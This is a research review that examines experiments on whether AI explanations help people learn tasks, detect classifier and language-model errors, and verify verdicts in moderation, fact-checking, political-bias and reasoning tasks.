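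The difference in the kind of explanation is a bigger obstacle to applying this to text classifiers. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a true, general statement that people can also use to answer the next question about avocados. Highlighted words don't state anything general, so the reader has to work out a general statement from them. The red and green highlights in the hotel-review experiment resemble the explanation-only condition, because participants saw the evidence and had to reach the label themselves. However, nobody tested those participants again without the highlights.

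### Practice with bees, scans and buildings

*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) describes a larger experiment with photographs, which found no learning. It asked 1,200 crowdworkers to tell apart three species of wild bee that people often confuse. They classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from the neural network ResNet50, and ten more alone. One group of 200 saw only the network's label, and another saw its confidence score too. The other four groups also saw explanations, either similar photographs from the training data or small image patches that stood for visual concepts, marked as relevant or irrelevant.

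In all six groups, accuracy rose while people had the network's help and then returned to roughly its original level. Explanations made no noticeable difference to accuracy at either point, but they did affect which mistakes people accepted. When the network was wrong, people matched its label 47% of the time if they saw only the label, and 63% or 69% of the time if they saw similar photographs, depending on how the photographs were chosen. Similar examples had helped people catch errors in Chen and colleagues' biography task, where the displays showed when the model had been wrong about the examples. The bee displays showed photographs that the network had given the same label, so they could only support its answer.

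The bee experiment was a hard test of learning. Nobody told participants whether they were right, the network had performed poorly on half the photographs in every set, and participants earned 6 cents per batch of tasks. No group worked through the middle ten photographs without the network, so tiredness could have cancelled out a small improvement.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) had novices practise reading cancer scans with an AI, then tested them on new scans without it. They outperformed people who had practised alone. The advantage was smaller but remained when the AI gave only the location of a suspicious spot and the probability of cancer, without the diagnostic features that had served as explanations. A scan with a reliable probability of cancer is much like a labelled example used to train a classifier, and people can learn from such examples too. Some of what people seem to learn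 from explanations may therefore come from seeing the right answers.

These experiments provide little evidence about longer periods. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI. Their judgements improved during the conversations, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides firmer evidence that practice with an AI can leave people worse off. People who had used an AI assistant, rather than a classifier with explanations, solved fewer fraction problems afterwards than a control group.

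### Wrong explanations for right answers

If people learn from explanations, they may also learn from bad ones. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with explanations that gave a wrong reason for a right answer, an error that is easy to miss. The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong explanations described features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

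Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group had, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in writing, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The starting scores in this table follow from the published final scores and gains:

| Help in the middle stage | Before | With help | After | Written descriptions |
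|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer, right explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' data provide some evidence that people learned false reasons from wrong explanations, but little evidence that this made them worse at naming the style. People who had seen wrong explanations wrote significantly worse descriptions than people who had seen only the right answers. Their descriptions were also worse than those of people who had seen right explanations, but not significantly so. They still improved by 11 points, and their final accuracy was not significantly lower than that of any other group. The researchers' conclusion that wrong explanations damaged people's later ability to do the task is therefore broader than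 their data support.

The researchers also point out that after the AI's help ended, accuracy fell most sharply in the group that had seen wrong explanations. But all three groups with an AI had been copying right answers, and losing those answers would lower their scores whatever they had learned. Accuracy also fell nearly as much in the group that had seen no explanations.

Participants didn't clearly learn more from correct explanations either. The group that saw them had the highest final score, but it had also started highest, and it gained 13.7 points compared with 13.8 for the group that saw only answers. With 40 people per group and six buildings in each unaided test, the experiment could have missed moderate effects in either direction. Participants could also open a correct description of the three styles while they worked, which may have protected them from the false reasons. People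 reading a language model's explanation of why a review is fake usually have no such description to check it against.

### Learning when the model fails

People can learn where a classifier goes wrong only if they find out when it was wrong, and most experiments never tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

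They then compared how far people with an AI did better or worse than the better of the two alone. The results are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the combination did worse:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Feedback made the largest difference when people also had explanations, and there was no sign that it mattered when they didn't. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome. For example, if highlights in long reviews often accompany wrong labels, only someone who learns which labels were wrong can notice the pattern.

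The evidence that explanations with feedback bring a real benefit is still thin. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also involved feedback, and the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. The evidence that explanations without feedback go with poor results is stronger, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within one experiment, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having people and an AI with more similar abilities. Berger and colleagues checked 12 such differences one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but these checks can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

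Bansal and colleagues' experiments show how such a correlation could arise even if explanations don't contribute to it. All their participants received feedback, and when working with the model they did better than either people or the model alone, whether or not they saw explanations.

The contract experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues is closer to the direct comparison that Berger and colleagues call for, because it had versions with and without feedback. When people had highlights as well as feedback, they corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, the opposite of what one would expect from the reanalysis. However, the experiment included too few mistakes for this to be strong evidence.

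Feedback can also fail if the explanations are inaccurate. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with line graphs, participants first practised on 20 graphs and were told the AI's answer after each one. When the explanatory shading was fully correct, their average accuracy at predicting the AI rose reliably above chance by the seventh graph. It never did when the shading was 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants were learning to predict the AI rather than to catch its mistakes, but someone who can't find the rule behind an AI's answers is unlikely to know when that rule gives wrong ones.

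The choice of examples also matters. All ten reviews in each of Lai and colleagues' tutorials happened to be ones the classifier had labelled correctly, so the tutorials showed participants none of its mistakes. The researchers give this as a possible reason why the tutorials didn't teach people how far to trust the classifier.

People may gradually improve over a long series of cases, and an average over the whole session would hide this. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed during the session. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data for three studies and found that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were only when the display contained useful clues to its reliability.

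### School students who build their own classifiers

People may understand explanations better if they have made a classifier themselves. *StoryQ* (Finzer, Chao and colleagues, 2022) describes a free, browser-based program that lets school students do this without coding. They choose words or other features, train a logistic regression on labelled texts and inspect the result. According to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence in English Language Arts with StoryQ* (Chao, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), the program displays a prediction by giving each word in a review a bar whose length shows its weight. The bar points right if the word is evidence for "positive" and left if it is evidence for "negative". Students can also watch the weights change during training. In one example, the weight of "like" goes from −0.01 to −0.24 and the weight of "great" from 0.05 to 0.46.

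*High school students' data modeling practices and processes* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) followed 28 students in a journalism class who used StoryQ for fifteen 45-minute lessons. None had any training in AI. They built classifiers for reviews of ice-cream shops, first with words they chose and then with every word in the reviews. The researchers recorded the classroom and five students' screens, and collected the whole class's written answers.

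Students began with words that sounded positive or negative to them, such as "delicious" and "rude". The program then showed them where they were wrong. One student expected "like" to be a good sign, but more than half of the reviews containing it were negative. When she read them, she found phrases such as "don't like" and "taste like soap". The classifiers that used every word produced more surprises:

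| Word | Weight | Positive reviews with the word | Negative reviews with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.21 | 38 | 15 |
| die | 0.07 | 4 | 0 |
| going | −0.17 | 12 | 22 |
| even | −0.32 | 20 | 47 |
| ordered | −0.39 | 13 | 42 |

"Die" is positive because customers call ice cream "to die for". A student suggested that "going" is negative because people write that they are never going back. "Ordered" may be negative because customers mention an order when it arrives cold or wrong. Qu and colleagues studied puzzling words like these, and StoryQ offers similar help by showing students how often a word appears under each label and letting them click through to the reviews.

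Students also tested their classifiers on reviews they had written. One wrote a positive review that called the ice cream "heavenly" and, at the end, "the one that got away", but the classifier labelled it negative. She discovered that it ignored "heavenly", so she changed the word to "amazing" and replaced "got away" with "you love". She had realised that the classifier responded to particular words rather than to her meaning.

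Other students misunderstood what they had built. The classifier that used every word was much more accurate than their hand-made ones, and one student wrongly concluded that it must be reading sentences, when it was still counting single words, only more of them. Students also tended to add and remove words until accuracy rose, although the researchers had hoped they would read the misclassified reviews and look for the cause of the errors.

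*Modeling Unstructured Data* (Tatar, Yoder and colleagues, 2021) reports that two experienced teachers had trouble with a similar point when they tried an early version. The task was to separate clickbait from news headlines, and the word "you" had the largest weight in favour of clickbait. The teachers could see that only one headline with "you" was not clickbait, but they needed the researchers to explain how that led to the weight. It seems that even adults who teach English or mathematics can read a weight without understanding where it comes from.

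Chao and colleagues tested the 28 students before and after the lessons, and report that their ideas of AI changed from a robot or helper to a system built to imitate human intelligence. The students also showed an understanding of data, features and models. Of the 19 who returned a feedback form, 13 rated the lessons "awesome" or "pretty good".

The study had no control group, so these results don't show what the word weights contributed. The students also had a teacher, class discussions, videos and about 11 hours of lessons, any of which could have changed their answers. A control class could have had the same lessons and trained the same classifiers without seeing the weights. In the closest existing comparison, Kulesza and colleagues' experiment with an email sorter, people understood the sorter better when they had explanations and editing tools. Neither study tested whether people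 could later understand an explanation from a classifier they hadn't worked with.

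## Written explanations of toxicity and news labels

A written explanation can state an assumption that a highlight can only point to. For example, the remark "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!" contains no offensive word, but it is sexist if the speaker assumes that a woman couldn't have written the program herself. Highlighting "your boyfriend" would leave readers to work out what is wrong with the remark. A written explanation can also show why a post full of swear words is harmless, or add facts from outside the text, such as who made a claim. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong label sound reasonable, and with toxicity or political bias, readers may have no agreed answer to check the label against.

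### Implied stereotypes in online posts

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, tested sentences of this kind on 454 crowdworkers who played the role of content moderators. Each person judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, and a fine-tuned classifier had mislabelled the other 20. Half of those were toxic posts with a subtle stereotype, like the remark about the boyfriend, and the other half were harmless posts that looked toxic, like a furious complaint about rain. Participants could allow a post, let users choose to hide it, put a warning on it, or block it.

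One group had no help. A second saw only GPT-3.5's judgment of which people the post targeted. A third also saw a sentence GPT-3.5 wrote about the implied stereotype, and a fourth saw explanations the researchers wrote. For harmless posts, the sentence instead gave a reason to leave them up, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 on the hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts. Each person judged ten hard toxic posts, so the researchers' explanations led to about 0.7 more correct judgments per person on those posts, and GPT-3.5's led to about 0.2 more.

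GPT-3.5's explanations helped less at least partly because many were wrong:

| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations correct | People who saw them correct | Researchers' explanations correct | People who saw them correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Hard, harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.0% |

For one toxic post, GPT-3.5 generated a reason to consider it harmless. Of the people who read that reason, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help. When GPT-3.5 identified the stereotype in a post about transgender people, the share of correct judgements rose from 39.7% to 60.2%.

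The table groups the four answer options into two, toxic or not. On hard toxic posts, the gap between the two groups is 7.7 points in the table but 4.8 points based on the reported gains. The two sets of figures were probably scored differently, so the small gain from GPT-3.5's explanations may depend on the scoring method.

Every explanation revealed its verdict, and no group saw the correct verdict without a reason, so some of the benefit of the researchers' explanations may have come from the verdict alone. The group that saw only the target provides a partial check. GPT-3.5 named a target when it classified a post as toxic and gave "N/A" when it didn't, so this group could infer GPT-3.5's verdict too, but they were no more accurate than people without help. They were also more likely to call the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations), perhaps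 because the target's name alone left them wondering what was wrong with the post.

In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations that language models had written for a hate-speech detector. Some commented that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The detector also tended to flag too much.

### Professional moderators

Crowdworkers may need a sentence to notice a stereotype, but professional moderators already know what to look for. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat and asked each to judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the paragraph of policy that the post supposedly violated, and a third with coloured tags that marked parts of the post and gave the role of each. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be tagged as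 the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. These structured explanations mark words, as highlights do, but also show why the words matter, as sentences do.

The tags cut the average time per post by 7.4%, from 18.14 seconds to 16.80. That would save about 18 minutes of the four hours it takes to review 800 posts. The policy paragraphs saved no time, and neither kind of explanation changed accuracy.

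| | Policy paragraph | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators who got faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who got slower | 7 | 3 |
| Always took the explanation into account | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. The three who were slower with tags had all started with them. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual ones, so everyone probably needed time to adjust at first. The researchers varied the order, so this adjustment period should have little effect on the average.

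The tags came from human annotators, not a classifier. To make the task realistic, Calabrese and colleagues presented 10% of the posts as violations when they were harmless, and gave wrong explanations for another 10%. The best existing system for producing such tags had an F1 score of 0.53, so the time saving applies to a much better system than any available in 2024.

The two experiments suggest different uses for explanations. With good sentences, the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment became more accurate, but their median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. The moderators became faster but no more accurate. Some of this difference is probably due to the format of the explanations rather than to expertise, because toxicity highlights had also made Carton and colleagues' crowdworkers faster without making them more accurate. Marks on the post can direct readers to the relevant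 words without adding text to read, as a separate sentence does.

### Journalists and crowdworkers

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers (the non-experts) and 27 journalists (the experts) to rate the truthfulness of eight news articles before and after seeing an AI's rating. The researchers simulated the AI and made its ratings wrong for two articles. One group saw only the AI's rating, another also saw highlights and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, partly from summaries on fact-checking sites, so the explanations could include facts that weren't in the article.

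AI assistance with all three displays combined raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%, and the journalists' from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance nearly to the journalists' level but made no difference to the journalists' performance.

The evidence that the sentences themselves mattered is weaker than this suggests. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both saw highlights, but not when both saw written explanations. However, the gap wasn't significant with the rating alone either, and with only eight to ten journalists per display, a real gap could easily go undetected. The journalists also had little room to improve, since their 88% accuracy on eight articles is about one mistake each.

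Both kinds of explanation made crowdworkers trust the AI more. On the two articles the AI got wrong, both groups followed it less than usual, but crowdworkers followed it much more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues blame the written explanations in particular for blind trust. But their main comparison of the articles combines the three displays, so it doesn't show how much of that trust came from the written explanations.

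### Explanations that agree or conflict

The explanations in the 2024 experiment were an idealised version of what a machine might produce. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, used explanations that GPT-4o wrote for claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false. GPT-4o wrote two explanations per claim, in separate requests. The content explanation was based only on the claim's wording, and the social explanation was based on the speaker's job, party and record and where they made the claim.

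One of the claims was "No city in the state can quarantine itself without state approval", which is true. In the content explanation, GPT-4o criticised the absolute "No" as a possible oversimplification and objected to a passive verb, although the claim has none. In the social explanation, it noted that the speaker, Andrew Cuomo, was the governor of New York and would know the rules. Neither explanation gives evidence of what the rules were. GPT-4o was judging how trustworthy the claim looked rather than checking it against evidence.

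In the first study, 213 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19. People in four of the groups judged each claim again after reading an explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Perceived usefulness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People who saw conflicting explanations were no more accurate than people who saw none, yet they rated the explanations as more useful than people who saw only one kind did. Gong and colleagues suggest that each person could find support in the conflicting pair for what they already believed, but they found no strong evidence for this in their analysis.

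The researchers left out GPT-4o's final verdict to isolate the effect of the explanations. But each explanation still supported either "true" or "false", and people had to pass a test of whether they had noticed which or, if they saw two explanations, whether the two agreed. When two explanations conflicted, one supported the right answer and the other the wrong one. The pattern in the table is therefore roughly what we would expect if people followed the implied verdicts and learned nothing from the reasons. Showing another group only the verdicts would have tested this.

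Agreement between the two explanations was also a poor sign that GPT-4o was right. In the full set of claims, its final verdict was correct 43.7% of the time when the explanations agreed and 87.2% of the time when they conflicted. The explanations must have been more accurate for the claims used in the experiment, because people could hardly have reached 85% by following explanations that were usually wrong.

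Two other details cast doubt on the size of the effect. The published average and spread imply that 33 of the 41 people who saw agreeing explanations got seven claims right and the other eight got six, which is unusually uniform. Gong and colleagues also report that people in every group mostly kept their first answers, with no significant difference between groups. If the agreeing group had started at 57.7% like the control group, it would have had to change at least 27% of its answers to reach 85.1%, so the groups may have differed before they read any explanations.

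The second study, with 231 people, showed the explanations one after the other and added political claims. People were right on 69% to 78% of claims when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. The control group, which saw no explanations, was right on 48% of COVID-19 claims and 56% of political claims. Accuracy with conflicting explanations was therefore far below the control group's, although Gong and colleagues describe these explanations as failing to improve accuracy. Someone who picked one of the two explanations at random would be right half the time, so participants must have tended to follow the wrong one. The researchers didn't include the control group in their significance tests.

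Showing people explanations for both labels doesn't always do harm. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people rated how hateful tweets were. Their average ratings stayed almost unchanged when they read an explanation for "hateful" alongside one for "not hateful". A single explanation for the correct label moved ratings further towards that label.

### Short and longer reasons for a political label

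Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person labelled three extracts, saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and labelled them again. Half of the participants saw a one-sentence explanation of about 25 words, and the others saw three points totalling about 54 words.

The reference label for each article was the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating site, assigns to its publisher. GPT-4o's labels matched the reference 49% of the time, and people's first answers 47%.

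| | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4o at first | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| Agreed with GPT-4o at the end | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Changed their answer | 7.5% | 19.9% |
| Adopted GPT-4o's label after disagreeing at first | 10 of 68 | 32 of 76 |
| Rise in confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Final agreement with GPT-4o didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.17). But the people with detailed explanations had started out agreeing less often, so they had moved further toward agreement. After adjusting for people's first answers, Wang and colleagues found that this group's odds of agreeing at the end were about three times as high as the other group's, a significant difference. This adjusted result is the better measure of persuasion, but it is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 8.4, and only 51 of the 372 answers changed.

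The longer explanations may not have caused the whole difference in switching. GPT-4o produced the two versions in separate runs, which gave different labels to eight of the 60 articles. The difference remained when the researchers excluded those articles. No group saw the label alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much the brief explanations added to the label.

The persuasion did not change how often people matched the reference labels overall. Nineteen answers changed from a mismatch to a match, 19 changed the other way, and 13 changed from one mismatch to another. When GPT-4o matched the reference, people's match rate rose from 68% to 76%, and when it didn't, their match rate fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence rose by 0.46 points in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

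### What "correct" means when people disagree

Wang and colleagues avoid calling the fall from 26% to 18% overreliance, because an article from a left-leaning publisher isn't necessarily left-leaning itself, and reasonable readers can disagree about a 77-word extract. They describe answers as matching or diverging from a reference label rather than as right or wrong. The labels aren't arbitrary, since two trained researchers who labelled the 60 extracts independently matched the reference on 90% and 82% of them. Most of their disagreements were about whether a subtly slanted article still counted as centre.

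The other experiments measured accuracy against different standards. For PolitiFact's claims, the standard is a fact-checker's verdict, which depends on evidence. For moderation, it can be a written policy, so a post is toxic if it breaks the rules, regardless of how any one reader feels. Zhang and colleagues and Calabrese and colleagues both used a written policy because a platform has to make one decision per post. An explanation can be right about the rules and still fail to convince someone who disagrees with them.

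This may be why the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment rejected so many correct explanations. For every hard toxic post, they saw an explanation that the researchers considered right, but they still gave the "wrong" answer 36% of the time. In one of those posts, the writer wants a boy to carry something because it is "too heavy for you". A person can understand why someone would call that sexist and still consider it polite. More liberal participants were also more accurate than conservative ones, perhaps partly because their views were closer to the researchers'.

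Even professionals' accuracy is hard to interpret. Without explanations, the Snapchat moderators scored between 73% and 92%, measured against crowdworkers' labels. On a real platform, the moderators' own decisions would determine which labels count as correct.

When there is no agreed answer, researchers can measure how much people agree with each other, but explanations can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. In the news experiment, agreement between participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, as people moved towards GPT-4o's labels. *Closing the Loop* (2023) reports a similar pattern among annotators judging whether social-media posts were undisclosed advertising. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanations agreed more with each other and with the model.

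A convincing explanation can also cast doubt on a dataset's labels. *HateXScore* (2026) describes a post containing a racial slur that a dataset labels as not hateful. A model labelled the post hateful and explained that the slur was derogatory, and the researchers suggest that the model's answer might be more reliable than the dataset's. They also note that some annotators may have read the word as slang within the group it refers to. The model's explanation is clear but doesn't show which reading is right, because that depends on who wrote the post and for whom.

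## Checking a language model's verdict

Readers can in principle check whether a factual claim is true or a solution to a logic problem is correct, which they can't do for many judgements of hate or bias. A language model usually writes an argument for its verdict on such a claim or problem. If readers can check that argument, it may help them in a way that highlighted words in a hotel review can't.

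### Explanations as a way to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the route. A person can check the route in seconds, even if finding one would take a long search, so they can accept the routes that work and solve the other mazes themselves. This check doesn't depend on how the AI found the route, so Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision.

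Even a bad model can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and has help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If Avery always recognises the AI's correct answers and sorts the remaining pictures alone, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Highlighting part of a text can be enough for people to check some answers but not others. If a highlighted sentence in a trusted source says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, people can confirm his birthplace from that sentence alone. But they can't tell that a film review is positive from highlighted praise for the special effects, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To check that verdict, they have to read the whole review, as they would without the highlights.

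Some explanations can show that an AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. If an AI says a maze can be solved and gives a route, people can confirm the answer by following the route. If the route hits a wall, the maze may still have another way through. When the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit proves little. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

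Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 published results. In 21 of these, the explanations didn't allow verification, and people working with the AI never did better than both the AI alone and people alone. In three more, including Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews and law-school questions, people with the AI did beat both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI always beat both. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes also differ from the rest in other ways. In two of them, for example, people could interact with the AI instead of reading a fixed explanation. A fairer test would use the same claims throughout and vary only the means people have of checking them.

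### Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an experiment close to this. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people. The participants were in five groups of 16:

- One group saw only the claims.
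- One saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant.
- One saw a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5, working from the same ten paragraphs, gave its verdict and its reasons.
- One saw two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to argue once that the claim was true and once that it was false.
- One saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and the single explanation together.

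GPT-3.5's verdicts were 78% accurate with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 59.5% accurate without them. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the verdict in the single explanation, even for groups that didn't see that explanation. The two approximate figures follow from the columns beside them.

| Help | Accuracy, all claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
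| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read GPT-3.5's explanation were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic, or that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages.

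This fits the verifiability thesis. Someone who has only GPT-3.5's paragraph can't look up the facts in it, and can catch a mistake only if the paragraph contradicts itself. Contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly overruling an explanation (41%). For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

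Showing people arguments for both sides stopped them from simply copying GPT-3.5's verdict. This raised accuracy when the verdict was wrong and lowered it when the verdict was right, and both changes were statistically significant. Readers often can't tell which of the two arguments is right. For a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, GPT-3.5 wrote one paragraph saying he was third and another saying he was fifth, both citing Wikipedia. Fifth was correct, but nothing in the two paragraphs shows this. People mostly chose the argument that seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases, both paragraphs supported the same answer because GPT-3.5 had failed to make a case for the wrong side.

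People who saw both the passages and an explanation had the highest average accuracy, but they were not significantly more accurate than the passages group on either kind of claim, and they did no better than GPT-3.5 alone. If verification is what matters, the combination should work best, because people can learn from the explanation what to look for and then confirm it in the passages. The researchers had GPT-3.5 add citations to the passages to make this easier. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination has no advantage over passages alone. With 16 people per group, though, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly four points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

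The passages were also long, at nearly 1,900 words per claim, and for almost one claim in five they lacked some of the evidence needed to settle it. Even people who read only the passages were right on just 54% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

### How often people open the evidence

In everyday use, people can ignore the evidence altogether. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, one click revealed the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict.

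The 208 crowdworkers each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone also saw the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open. One group saw nothing else. Another saw a written explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the certainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

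| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Written explanations led people to open less of the evidence but had no significant effect on how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Participants apparently relied on the explanation in place of some of the reading, and their decisions were not noticeably better or worse.

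Participants in all three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence, and participants' comments support this, but the experiment can't prove it because every group had access to the evidence. The decision was also easier than in Si and colleagues' experiment, because participants could avoid a wrong verdict by choosing "do more research" without having to find the right one.

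The researchers had first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In a pilot, people read the documents, made up their minds and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit. When the evidence is short and relevant, people may not need the AI's verdict or its explanation.

Participants used the verdict more often when the model's certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). This couldn't help them, because the researchers had chosen claims so that the model was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. That choice may be why explaining the certainty had no benefit. The result might be different with a model that is more accurate when it is more certain.

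Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then guessed a source's quality from its style, and trusted documents with statistics more. Fok and Weld's example of Einstein's birthplace works only because the reader already trusts the source.

Sun's figure for the weak correlation between stated trust and behavior also comes from this experiment, and even that weak correlation is uncertain. The published correlation is positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. Since the groups didn't differ in trust, one of these results is probably a mistake.

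### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

A reader can check the argument in a logic question without an outside source. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested explanations on law-school admission (LSAT) questions and visual puzzles, which are reasoning problems rather than text classification.

In the LSAT experiment, 80 science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, answered ten hard questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answer. The second group also saw its explanation, the third also saw an explanation written by people, and the fourth also saw the probability ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

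| Help | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and human explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, well past ChatGPT-5's own 60%. No explanation did this for the fact-checking claims. People accepted more of ChatGPT-5's right answers and answered correctly more often when it was wrong, whereas most explanations of text classifiers have increased agreement with both right and wrong predictions. The human explanations didn't raise accuracy, and they hadn't in Bansal and colleagues' original LSAT experiment, from which they were taken.

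The verifiability thesis may partly explain this success. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write a sentence or two about each of the four options and how it relates to the question, and the reader can check each sentence against the question's text. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it also helps when the explanation and the problem are both in words. Another possibility is that the explanations made the questions easier to understand. The students were paid in Israeli shekels, so English may not have been their first language, and the study required good English but did not test it.

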